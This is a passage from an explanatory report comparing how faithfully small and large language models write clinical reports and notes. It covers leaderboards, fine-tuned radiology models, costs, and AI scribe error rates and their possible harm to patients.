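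The large models were better at telling the versions apart, classifying 52% and 54% of the sets correctly. The three smallest models managed 33–36%, close to chance. Yet recognizing false facts hardly affected the large models' writing. The large group scored 4.94 on real facts and 4.92 on false ones. Llama 4 Scout's correction of a battle's date, described earlier, was therefore an exception.

Across all nine models, false facts lowered the faithfulness score by 0.049 points when Kimi K3 was the judge and by 0.177 points when DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the same texts. If the researchers had used only DeepSeek, they would have had good reason to conclude that models resist facts that contradict their training.

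They trusted Kimi more because it agreed better with their own scores for some of the texts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, Kimi scored 0.71 and DeepSeek 0.56 on the 540 texts used to refine the judges' instructions. On 108 new texts, Kimi stayed at 0.71 but DeepSeek fell to 0.35. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the human scores on both sets, but scoring every text with it would have cost too much.

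The finding about size is more reliable than the error rates, because both judges ranked the models in nearly the same order but differed widely in how often they flagged errors. DeepSeek flagged hallucinations in 11.1% of the English texts and Kimi in 3.1%, while Kimi flagged several times as many omissions as DeepSeek, so a hospital can't treat either judge's figure as a model's true error rate.

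### What general leaderboards show

Public leaderboards cover more models, including proprietary ones. For *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on several kinds of factual task. In one part, models answer questions from memory, and in another they write long responses based on a supplied document. The table shows three pairs of models, with the larger or more capable model in each pair first.

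| Model | Correct from memory | Grounded in the supplied document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 54.7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% | 43.1% |

The lighter models were 32 to 43 percentage points behind when answering from memory, but only 4 to 12 points behind when given a document. The companies don't publish these models' sizes, and the models in each pair may also differ in training. Even so, the comparison suggests that a smaller model loses much more knowledge than faithfulness. Quiz results therefore overstate what a hospital would give up by choosing a smaller model.

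Models that answered more accurately from memory were not always more faithful to a source document. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory but 5 points lower when given a document. Claude 4.5 Opus and the smaller Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored almost the same with a document, at 62.1% and 61.8%.

Vectara, a company that sells tools for grounding AI answers in documents, runs a hallucination leaderboard for summaries. It relaunched the leaderboard in late 2025 with more than 7,700 articles, some medical and some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara prompts each model to use only the article, infer nothing, and keep the summary within 20% of the original length. A detection model called HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination. Hallucination rates were higher for longer and more complex articles.

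HHEM itself makes errors. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested an open version of it, not the commercial one behind the new leaderboard. Its accuracy on whole summaries averaged 65.8% across four datasets, where guessing would get 50%. The researchers, several of them from Vectara, developed an alternative called FaithJudge, which gives an LLM judge other summaries of the same article in which people have already marked the hallucinations. With the best judge, accuracy on the hardest dataset reached 84.0%, compared with at most 68.8% for earlier methods.

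The next table combines results from these leaderboards and *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). Lower is better in the first two columns of figures, and higher is better in the last. A dash means no figure is available.

| Model | Type | Hallucination rate, Vectara | Hallucination rate, FaithJudge | Grounded responses, FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Light | 3.3% | – | – |
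| Mistral Small | Small, 24 billion | – | 17.0% | – |
| Llama 3.3 | Large, 70 billion | – | 16.4% | – |
| Qwen2.5 | Large, 72 billion | – | 20.7% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | Large, no reasoning | – | 11.9% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | – | 6.7% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning | 13.6% | – | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | Over 10% | – | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reasoning | Over 10% | – | 61.8% |
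| Grok 4 | Reasoning | Over 10% | – | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | Over 10% | 9.8% | – |

All these models now have successors. According to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko, GPT-5.2 led the FACTS document test in March 2026 with 76.2%, only slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's earlier score.

Model size explains little in this table. Mistral Small did about as well as Llama 3.3 and better than Qwen2.5, though both have around three times as many parameters. Some models also rank differently across leaderboards. Gemini 3 Pro missed Vectara's top 25 but came fourth of 15 on the FACTS document test. One possible reason is that the tests treat unhelpful answers differently. In the first version of the FACTS test, a response failed if it didn't properly address the user's request, even if everything in it was correct (Google DeepMind, 2024). Vectara checks only for hallucinations, which favors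 short, cautious summaries.

### Why reasoning models sometimes summarize worse

Vectara found that several leading reasoning models hallucinated in more than 10% of summaries, about three times the rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but it doesn't explain why. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and developers train it largely by rewarding correct final answers to difficult problems. This training should still help a model follow a complicated medical chart.

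The most likely explanation is that these models include conclusions they have drawn from the text. Solving a problem requires going beyond the information given, which Vectara's prompt forbids. Some of the additions may be true. Annotators of the summaries behind FaithJudge used a separate label, "benign", for statements that were absent from the article but supported by general knowledge. Vectara's single rate doesn't distinguish these from dangerous inventions. The distinction is of limited help in medicine, because a reasonable inference can be wrong for a particular patient, as when GPT-4 attributed vertigo to a stroke.

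Length could also explain part of the difference, because a longer summary has more chances for error. A longer summary may also omit less, but Vectara's rate doesn't count omissions.

The pattern has exceptions. On FaithJudge, DeepSeek-R1 had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering (9.8% against 15.9%). On the FACTS document test, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 36.2%, below GPT-4.1, but GPT-5 scored almost twice as high as o3. A model's results can also vary between tests. GPT OSS 120B was the most faithful of the nine models in the Prague study, yet its hallucination rate exceeded 10% on Vectara's leaderboard. Kochelka and colleagues had set its reasoning to low, but they also used far shorter inputs and a different judge, so comparing the two results can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

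### What a decisive clinical test would need

Within a family of prompted models, faithfulness generally rises with size. The gain is steep up to roughly 10 billion parameters and slow after that, at least on short inputs, and it is probably larger when the model has more facts to convey. The pattern does not hold between families, where a well-trained model of 9 or 31 billion parameters can match or beat one above 100 billion. Reasoning training can also disrupt it. The clinical evidence is consistent with faithfulness rising with size. Larger models did better in SaFE-Scale when all had the same evidence, and GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on emergency summaries, but neither study tested different sizes of one model family writing reports.

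A decisive test would compare models from a single family, trained on the same data with the same methods, at perhaps 2, 9, 30 and 120 billion parameters. Every model would receive the same charts, prompt and length limit. Researchers would run each one with reasoning on and off, and vary the input from a paragraph of radiology findings to the record of a whole hospital stay. Some charts should have missing results, to test whether the models abstain from filling them in, and some should have genuine but unusual values that a knowledgeable model might wrongly correct.

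Clinicians who didn't know which model had written a draft would mark both hallucinations and omissions and rate the possible harm. A separate group would review the drafts as they would at work. This would show whether larger models' errors are harder for people to catch, as Hron and colleagues found for automatic detectors.

The main obstacle is labor. To distinguish a serious-error rate of 5% from one of 3% with conventional statistical confidence, researchers would need about 1,500 drafts from each model. At 15 minutes per draft, roughly what Hegselmann's annotators needed, that is 375 hours per model, or about 3,000 hours for four model sizes, each tested with reasoning on and off. Comparing the models on the same charts should reduce the number of drafts needed. An LLM judge could screen the drafts first, but clinicians would have to check its accuracy separately at each model size,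 in case it missed more of the larger models' errors.

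## Whether a small model trained for one kind of report can match a large one

The size trend in the Prague study comes from prompted models. A hospital can instead fine-tune a small model on thousands of reports of one type, so the model no longer has to infer from instructions what such a report should look like. This worked well at Lausanne for finding personal data, but that task only involved labeling words. Writing a report is harder, and the evidence is more mixed.

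### What fine-tuning changes and what it needs

Each fine-tuning example pairs an input, such as a radiologist's findings, with the text that someone wrote from it, and training makes the tokens of that text more probable. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of parameters, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the fine-tuned model uses

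$$W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. (Most versions also multiply $BA$ by a constant.) With $d = k = 4096$ and $r = 8$, $W$ contains about 16.8 million numbers and the correction only 65,536. This is why a hospital can fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters on one or two graphics processors.

The correction shifts probability towards whatever the training reports usually contain. This makes some errors less likely. For example, a model trained only on impressions without advice to patients is unlikely to add such advice. But the correction also makes typical content more likely when the input doesn't support it, such as references to prior exams that never took place.

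The training reports need a consistent format, because a model trained on conflicting formats may follow either one. The inputs also have to resemble those the model will receive in use. Above all, the method needs paired examples, and the best results have required a great many. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* describes MAIRA-X, a report writer developed with 3.1 million studies from the Mayo Clinic, more data than all but a few hospitals have. Nine radiologists who reviewed 600 studies without knowing who had written the reports found critical errors in 4.6% of the AI reports and 3.0% of the originals.

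### Reorganizing a finished report

A small model is most likely to match a large one when it only has to reformat existing content. Moll, Fay and colleagues (2025) tested this at Stanford in *Structuring Radiology Reports*, using models to turn free-text chest X-ray reports into a fixed template, with findings grouped by organ system and a numbered impression. The researchers fine-tuned several models with under 300 million parameters on 182,962 examples, then compared the best of them with eight open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on 223 radiologist-reviewed reports.

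The small model beat every larger model that was only prompted, even with two worked examples in the prompt. The margin depended heavily on the larger model's size. On GREEN, a measure that lists clinical errors, the prompted 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 53% of the small model's score and the 70-billion-parameter version reached 98.9%. Fine-tuning raised the 1-billion version to 92.9%. Some of the larger fine-tuned models slightly beat the small one on the findings section, by 3.6% on GREEN, but none beat it on the average of both sections.

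Missing or differently worded headings probably caused much of the prompted models' deficit. The scoring gave no points for an organ system if its heading was missing or didn't match the expected wording, such as "Lungs" instead of "Lungs and Airways". Fine-tuning more than tripled the larger models' average GREEN score on the findings, which had these headings, but raised their score on the impression, which had no such headings, by only 8.7%. A short program could correct many of these headings. In the researchers' own review, the small model and a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model each left out relevant findings in less than 1% of cases.

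Much of the small model's skill also came from a large one, because GPT-4 wrote all 182,962 training examples. The small model could have learned any mistake that GPT-4 made consistently. The radiologists who prepared the test reports also used GPT-4's versions as a reference, which probably favored models trained to imitate it. Moll and colleagues left GPT-4 out of the comparison for this reason. The study therefore shows that a small model can take over a routine job from a large one, but not that it would have done the job as well if trained without the large one's output.

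The comparison may also have been unfair to the largest model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had only one pass through the fine-tuning data because computing power was limited, while the other models had five. *An Empirical Evaluation of Low-Rank Adapted Vision–Language Models for Radiology Image Captioning* provides modest evidence that size can still help after fine-tuning. It used LoRA to train several models to describe radiology images. On a factuality scale from 0 to 1, the two best 7-billion-parameter models scored 0.118 and 0.109, and the best of the smaller models scored 0.093. However, all of these scores are very low, and one 7-billion-parameter model scored below two smaller ones.

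### Writing impressions in the house style

Writing an impression involves deciding which findings matter. In *PET-F2I*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on this task using reports on PET/CT scans, which combine a body scan with a radioactive tracer and are common in cancer care. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on about 40,000 reports. They used 500 other reports to compare it with 26 models that had received no fine-tuning and no examples.

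The main measure is the share of medical terms in the radiologist's impression that also appear in the model's. The second is the share of terms in the model's impression that are missing from the radiologist's, so lower is better.

| Model | Radiologist's terms included | Model's terms absent from the radiologist's impression | Format followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 81% | 16% | 94% |
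| Qwen2.5 7B, before fine-tuning | 34% | 66% | 95% |
| Qwen3 235B | 56% | 67% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53% | 54% | 98% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46% | 63% | 99% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that fine-tuning helped the model write what these radiologists would have written. On the main measure, it scored 1.4 times as high as the best competing model, which is less than the threefold improvement claimed in the abstract.

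The table provides much less evidence about hallucination. Liu and colleagues describe the second measure as the share of terms that the findings don't support, but their formula compares the model's impression with the radiologist's impression. If GPT-5.1 correctly repeated a finding that the radiologist chose to leave out, the formula counted it as unsupported. The software also looked for exact dictionary terms, so a synonym could count both as a missing term and as an unsupported one.

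Fine-tuned models have an advantage on such tests because they learn the style of the reference reports. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, measured how much style affects the scores. They had a language model rewrite reference chest X-ray reports in other common styles. Radiologists checked 480 of the rewrites and judged that 98.8% would lead to the same clinical decisions. Yet shortening the descriptions of normal findings changed the ranking of nine report-writing models on one standard measure. CheXOne rose from third to first, and Libra dropped from first to second.

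A few examples can teach a large model much of the local style without training. In *Evaluating the feasibility of using smaller Large Language Models for generating impressions*, Deli-Slavova and Hough gave three general models five sample reports each. With these examples, Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, slightly outscored Radiology-Llama2, a model trained on radiology reports. Radiology-Llama2 had scored 0.42 on word overlap in an earlier study. The other two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, also improved but still scored below Radiology-Llama2. GPT-4 had scored only 0.12 in the earlier study, probably because its wording or length differed, since it is unlikely to have missed most of the content. A fair test of a fine-tuned model should therefore give the frontier model some local examples and have clinicians compare both outputs with the source.

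### Reading the X-ray as well

Writing a report from an image is harder, because the model has to find the abnormalities itself. The best-known small model for this is LLaVA-Rad, which has 7 billion parameters. Zambrano Chaves, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a clinically accessible radiology multimodal model*, trained its image reader on 697,435 pairs of chest X-rays and reports from seven datasets. They then connected it to a general language model and fine-tuned the combination on reports from a Boston hospital. They also used GPT-4 to translate Spanish reports into English and remove references to earlier exams from others.

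LLaVA-Rad scored 12.1% higher on word overlap and 10.1% higher on RadGraph than Google's Med-PaLM M, which has 84 billion parameters. Med-PaLM M was ahead by less than 1% at naming five common findings. Both models had trained on the Boston reports, so familiarity with their style doesn't explain the result, which is fairly good evidence that a small specialist can match a larger one. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, did worse than LLaVA-Rad, but it was a general model with no such training.

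The researchers also counted errors with CheXprompt, their own measure, in which GPT-4 compares each report with the radiologist's. They checked it against six radiologists' error counts on 200 reports, and it agreed with the radiologists better than older measures did. By CheXprompt's count, LLaVA-Rad made fewer errors than the other models tested, which did not include Med-PaLM M. But only 6.79% of LLaVA-Rad's reports on the main test set were free of clinically significant errors. In the published version, *A clinically accessible small multimodal radiology model and evaluation metric* (2025), the researchers say that LLaVA-Rad is not ready for immediate clinical use.

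GPT-4V and Med-PaLM M are now several generations old, and smaller specialist models have outperformed LLaVA-Rad. In November 2026, Seibold, Jaus and colleagues introduced CheXTR, a pipeline system, in *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction*. A model with 110 million parameters predicts a list of findings, each with a location, severity and degree of certainty. A fixed template or a 2-billion-parameter language model then turns the list into a report.

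The table compares CheXTR with other models on two sets of chest X-rays. The first set comes from the Boston hospital that supplied CheXTR's training reports, and the second comes from elsewhere. The last row is a control that gives every patient the same report, the most common one in the training data.

| System | Parameters | Disease labels, Boston | GREEN, Boston | GREEN, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
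| CheXTR with template | 110 million | 0.626 | 0.289 | 0.510 |
| CheXTR with language model | 2 billion | 0.606 | 0.320 | 0.586 |
| CheXOne | 3.8 billion | 0.592 | 0.317 | 0.608 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 6.8 billion | 0.540 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| Qwen3.5, a general model | 9.4 billion | 0.501 | 0.309 | 0.638 |
| Same report for everyone | None | 0.037 | 0.188 | 0.649 |

CheXTR with a template was best at naming diseases, although it was the smallest model and did not use a language model to write the reports. Separating the choice of content from the wording seems to have helped. When the researchers trained the same image reader and 2-billion-parameter language model to write reports in one step, the disease-label score was 0.540 instead of 0.606.

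However, the template version scored worse than Qwen3.5 on GREEN for both sets. GREEN is the better guide to serious errors, according to Xu and colleagues' comparison with radiologists' counts, but even it failed badly on the second set, where many X-rays were normal and no model beat a report that ignores the image. The results are a good reason to develop pipelines further, but they don't show that CheXTR's reports are safer.

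### Specialists against current frontier models

None of the models in that table is a frontier model. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) makes a more relevant comparison. It tests a specialist model, which the radiology software company Harrison.ai trained on about 6.5 million imaging studies, against general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of which now have successors. One test imitated a British radiology exam in which candidates describe 25 abnormal X-rays for a maximum of 125 marks, with an average pass mark of about 73. The other columns show accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

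| Model | Median exam score | Diagnosis | Left or right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | 73.5 | 82.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0 | 77.6% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.0 | 67.9% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.0 | 59.9% | 77.3% |

The specialist's lead was large in the written exam but small on multiple-choice diagnosis. The contrast was sharper for MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, which got 79.3% of the diagnosis questions right but scored only 18 in the written exam. Good multiple-choice results are therefore a poor reason to trust a model of any size with reports.

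The exam probably understates what the general models could do. Harrison.ai ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off and limited Claude Opus 4.7 to 100 tokens per answer, while its own model could use 300. Harrison.ai also built the exam and had a language model mark the answers. The company doesn't disclose its model's size, so the result supports using specialized models, but not necessarily small ones.

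Mall and colleagues also cite a study by Hong (2026) in which radiologists compared AI-written reports. The company's earlier radiology model, Harrison.Rad 1, hallucinated in 5.7% of cases, compared with 10.8% for the general model Gemini 2.5 and 19.3% for MAIRA-2, a chest X-ray specialist with about 7 billion parameters. Training a model for radiology therefore did not guarantee faithfulness. This comparison is probably the most informative result here, because it concerns hallucination directly and includes a small specialist.

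### Where narrow models fail

The clearest warning comes from a study at the Charité hospital in Berlin, *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* (Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on 1,900 reports on thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from an artery in the brain, and had them write the impression for 100 more. Two radiologists checked the output of the four models with the best automatic scores, all of which had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

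| What the radiologists checked | Range across the four models |
|---|---|
| Summaries with a hallucination | 23–25% |
| Correct vessel, when the summary named one | 59–64% |
| Correct side, when the summary gave one | 70–79% |
| Correct blood-flow score, in 83 reports that contained one | 66–71% |
| Complications or other extra details mentioned, in 53 reports that had some | 25–38% |
| Summaries with a grammar mistake | 12–21% |

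About 45% of the hallucinations gave the wrong side and 31% the wrong vessel. A summary with either error still looks normal, because every thrombectomy report names a vessel and a side. Fine-tuning had taught the models which details belong in an impression, but not to take them reliably from the findings. In one case, a patient bled during the procedure and the bleeding stopped by itself. All the models left this out and stated that there had been no complications.

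Some of the training impressions were incomplete, which may have taught the models to leave things out. The researchers also stored the models' parameters at reduced precision to save memory, which can lose detail. They didn't test a frontier model, so it is unknown whether one would have done better on the same reports. GPT-5.4's lead on left-and-right questions in the Harrison.ai tests gives some reason to expect that one would, but answering a question about one side is easier than getting every side right in a summary.

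Rare findings are another weakness. CheXTR detected only about 5% of those whose names appeared fewer than 1,000 times in its training reports. A simple calculation shows why rarity is such a problem. Suppose a finding occurs in one report in 500, and the model sees a feature in the image that is 100 times more common when the finding is present. The chance that the patient has it is then

$$\frac{100 \times \frac{1}{500}}{100 \times \frac{1}{500} + \frac{499}{500}} \approx 17\%$$

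A model that writes only the most probable statement will leave the finding out, even though a radiologist would want to know about a 17% chance of something serious. A larger model trained on the same reports would have the same problem unless it read the image better. Developers can reduce the problem by showing the model more examples of rare cases, as Mall and colleagues did, or by making the model mention serious findings at a lower probability, which would cause more false alarms.

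Narrow models also keep one hospital's reporting style when used at another. CheXTR's language-model writer kept the Boston wording on X-rays from elsewhere, and two of its text scores fell below the template's as a result. The difference in wording may be harmless, but a change in what a department expects a report to contain is a bigger problem. If a hospital redesigns its template, it can edit a prompted model's instructions the same day, whereas a fine-tuned model may need new examples and another round of testing.

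Long and varied records are the hardest case. In Berlin, two of the models stopped mid-sentence on one long report, although it was within their input limit. Liu and colleagues trained their PET/CT model on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, which is enough for one scan report but not for the chart of a long hospital stay. All the successful fine-tuned models described here worked on a single report or imaging study. For discharge summaries, the nearest evidence is Hegselmann's study, in which a fine-tuned Llama 2 hallucinated more than GPT-4. But that Llama 2 was fine-tuned on only 100 examples, so a small model trained on more might do better.

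### Privacy, cost and control

Hospitals have good reasons unrelated to faithfulness for choosing small models. The most important is privacy, because a model on the hospital's own machines can work without sending patient data to an outside company. If the law or hospital policy forbids sending the data out, as at Lausanne, the hospital may have to use a small model or none. The small model's reports then have to be good enough to save clinicians work safely, whether or not a frontier model would write better ones.

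Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs reliable?*, recommend local models for clinical notes partly for these reasons. They gave 12 models, none of them fine-tuned for the task, transcripts of 112 role-played consultations and had each model write every note ten times. They rated Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) the most reliable overall, followed by Mistral Small (22 billion). For a typical transcript, 80% of the possible pairs of Llama's ten notes matched exactly, as happens when nine notes are identical and one differs.

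Repeatability makes a model easier to test but doesn't make its notes accurate. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters typically wrote the same note all ten times, yet its notes were the least similar to those by experts. GPT-4o-mini came closest to the experts' notes, scoring 87.3 out of 100, compared with 85.9 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 85.7 for Mistral Small. These scores measure similarity of meaning, so a note with one wrong dose could still score highly. The study supports the view that local models are usable for notes, but it can't show that they are as faithful as non-local ones.

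The models differ far more in cost than in these scores. Moll and colleagues measured the time and cost of reorganizing one report on rented graphics processors, at January 2025 prices.

| Model | Processors | Time per report | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, 0.28 billion parameters | 1 | 3.1 seconds | $0.0043 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 1 | 10.7 seconds | $0.015 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 1 | 21 minutes | $1.76 |
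| Llama 3, 70 billion | 4 | 37.7 seconds | $0.21 |

On one processor, the largest model took over 400 times as long as the small one and cost over 400 times as much. That comparison exaggerates the difference, probably because the large model was too big for one processor's memory. With four processors, the large model took 12 times as long and cost 49 times as much.

Even then, the saving is only about 20 cents per report, which would pay for about six seconds of a radiologist's time at \$120 an hour. A cheaper model that made each report take ten seconds longer to check would cost the hospital more overall. Cost is a stronger argument where money for equipment is scarce, or where a hospital wants to process millions of old reports that nobody will check one by one.

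Running a model locally also gives a hospital control over updates. Moll and colleagues point out that a hospital relying on a company's model may face higher prices or unpredictable changes in the terms of use. The company may also replace the model, and the hospital then has to repeat its safety tests. A hospital can avoid this by keeping a local model unchanged, but it then has to notice when new scanners, procedures or report formats have made the model less accurate, and it needs staff who can retrain the model.

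## What false statements in clinical reports cost, and how often reviewers catch them

Any model a hospital chooses will produce some drafts that contain false statements. The harm depends on whether a reviewer catches them and, if not, on what later readers do with them. Published error rates don't measure either of these. For AI scribes, the rates range from under 2% to 97%, largely because researchers have counted different things.

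### How one false sentence spreads

*One note in three*, the study of three commercial scribes described earlier, includes a consultation about chest pain in which the recording missed the patient's answer to a question about allergies. One scribe wrote that the patient was allergic to aspirin. The study involved no real patients, but in a hospital, a doctor who suspected a heart attack might have read the note and withheld aspirin, a standard early treatment.

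A false statement in a report could also reach other documents. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the MHRA, Britain's medical device regulator, describes AI scribes that turn a conversation into entries for a patient's medication and problem lists, suggest clinical codes, or draft a discharge letter from the patient's record and earlier summaries. Where payment depends on codes, a false diagnosis can end up on a bill.

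Once a clinician signs a note, it becomes a source for other documents. If the note lists a false allergy, a model that drafts a discharge letter from it can repeat the error while staying faithful to the note. An automatic checker would pass the letter because it agrees with the record, and a doctor who reads about the allergy two years later has little reason to doubt it. The best chance to catch the error is therefore before the clinician signs the note, while they still remember the conversation with the patient.

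The audits of scribes don't trace errors beyond the note, so their severity ratings are estimates of possible harm. England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, has begun to look for actual harm and expects to report in summer 2027. According to its *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, hospitals are adopting scribes faster than the safety implications are being worked out.

### Why 1.47% and one note in three can both be right

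Three recent studies give the most useful error rates. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tested a system under development at the scribe company Tortus. Fifty doctors helped check its notes against the transcripts, sentence by sentence. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians at the University of California, Davis, to assess drafts from their own clinics in 2024. *One note in three* tested three scribes on 142 consultations in the summer of 2026, and AI models did most of the checking.

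| Study | What the rate counts | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Note sentences with a hallucination | 191 of 12,999 | 1.47% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Note sentences with a major hallucination | 84 of 12,999 | 0.65% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Transcript sentences wrongly omitted | 1,712 of 49,590 | 3.45% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Transcript sentences wrongly omitted, major | 286 of 49,590 | 0.58% |
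| Taylor and colleagues | Notes with a hallucination | 41 of 356 | 11.5% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Notes with an omission | 64 of 356 | 18.0% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Notes with an error that risked serious harm | 19 of 356 | 5.3% |
| *One note in three* | Notes with at least one verified error of any kind | 177 of 565 | 31.3% |

Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when nobody corrected it. Their rates look tiny because a sentence is a small unit. The 450 notes averaged 29 sentences each. If every sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the share of notes with at least one would be

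$$1-(1-0.0147)^{29} \approx 35\%$$

Hallucinations tend to cluster, so the true share of notes containing one was probably lower. It can't have been above 42%, because there were 191 hallucinated sentences across 450 notes. The omission rate, unlike the hallucination rate, is calculated per transcript sentence, and works out at 3.8 omissions per note.

The 1.47% is also an average over 18 versions of the system, some much worse than others. In one version, the model first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them, like a pipeline system. Its 25 notes contained 54 hallucinated sentences, more than a quarter of the total for all 450 notes. A version with a structured prompt and no such step had nine. Separating content from wording evidently doesn't help if a language model does both steps and the first is unreliable, because the second step then works from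 the first one's mistakes. But this was only one attempt at such a design, and Hunter's rule-based program for newborn care didn't have this source of error because it used no language model.

Another prompt change reduced major hallucinations from four to one and major omissions from 24 to 10, again in 25 notes. The new prompt instructed the model to write "unknown" where the transcript gave no status for a problem, to include every important negation, and to use bullet points and single words instead of sentences. The older prompt already called for broken sentences, so plainer writing probably doesn't explain much of the gain.

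*One note in three* reports a rate of 31.3%, which is the share of notes with at least one error that remained after checking. An AI model searched the 565 notes and proposed 13,678 errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to check. That model and a second one then tried to refute each of these, and a third model settled their disagreements. The 618 errors that remained came from 177 notes.

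Separate searches could report the same mistake, so some of the 618 findings repeat each other. In the thumb-splint error described earlier, two of the scribes recorded the splint as applied, although the clinician had switched to a wrist brace. That consultation produced 11 findings from at most three notes. The researchers grouped the 618 findings into about 265 distinct errors. The headline figure counts each note once, however many findings it contains.

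The same mistake would look minor in a per-sentence error rate. One wrong sentence in a 29-sentence note is an error rate of about 3%, but the next clinician would still read that the patient left with a device they never received.

The headline figure also depends on how strict the checking models are. One model reviewed a sample of the proposed errors twice, accepting 9.3% under the strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The share of sampled notes with an error was 28% under the strict instruction and 97% under the lenient one. The strict count probably leaves out many real but lesser errors, because a physician who reviewed 21 counted errors and nine rejected ones judged 20 of the counted errors and all nine of the rejected ones to be genuine.

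However, the scribes had no access to a patient record, which in many hospitals would supply the patient's name and sex. Their notes often included made-up names, sexes and calendar dates. Excluding these errors lowers the headline rate to 24.8%. The rate also varied between products, from 21.3% to 42.3%.

*One note in three* and Asgari's study both used PriMock, a public collection of consultations between real clinicians and actors. In *One note in three*, 43.4% of the notes from PriMock consultations contained a verified error. The notes in the two studies could therefore be of roughly similar quality, even though one study found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences and the other found errors of some kind in 43% of notes.

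Taylor's rates come from real visits, which makes them the most relevant to a hospital, but they may be too low. The physicians judged the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and could easily have forgotten the details the scribe left out. All 31 physicians had also volunteered to try the software.

### Which errors someone can act on

Physicians in the Davis study rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if left uncorrected.

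| Rating | Error in the draft |
|---|---|
| 1 | Included irrelevant details, such as the patient's ability to use a computer |
| 2 | Gave the results of an electrocardiogram as those of an echocardiogram |
| 3 | Stated wrongly that the patient was on methadone, an opioid |
| 4 | Added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain |
| 5 | Stated wrongly that the patient should continue their current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug |

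The top two errors are instructions to the next reader. The detail about computers is just as visible in the note, but nobody would treat the patient differently because of it. Asgari and colleagues similarly found that major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a note that covers what happens next. They classed an invented urgent referral to the emergency department as major, and invented advice to rest and keep taking a common painkiller as minor.

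A false statement can also do harm by stopping someone from acting. *One note in three* lists 32 findings in which a scribe recorded a planned test as already done, including a heart tracing that the patient still had to arrange with reception. A doctor who reads that a test is complete has no reason to order it. Another 42 findings concern telephone consultations written up as if the doctor had examined the patient. A later doctor might then skip an examination, believing one had already been done.

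The number of words an error changes is a poor guide to its severity, because one missing word can do more harm than an extra paragraph of polite filler. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient in England whose test result read "null demyelination". The scribe dropped the word "null", so the patient was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis.

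Hallucinations were more often serious than omissions. In Asgari's study, 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions. In Taylor's study, 9 of the 41 notes with a hallucination had one rated 4 or 5, compared with 7 of the 64 notes with an omission. But Asgari's system made so many more omissions that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84, so a hospital that tracked only hallucinations would have missed most of the major errors.

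Severity ratings are uncertain. The Davis physicians gave "increase dose if symptoms improve" only a 3, although it contradicted the treatment plan and looks at least as easy to act on as the aspirin instruction. In *One note in three*, the checking models rated 2 of 44 invented dates as highly important, but 12 were critical under a written clinical rubric. An invented date is harmless for a sore throat, but whether a stroke patient receives a clot-dissolving drug can depend on when symptoms began.

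A low mean rating can hide serious errors, as it did with the false stroke diagnosis in the emergency summaries that Williams and colleagues studied. The number of serious errors per thousand notes is more useful for a safety decision.

### How human notes compare

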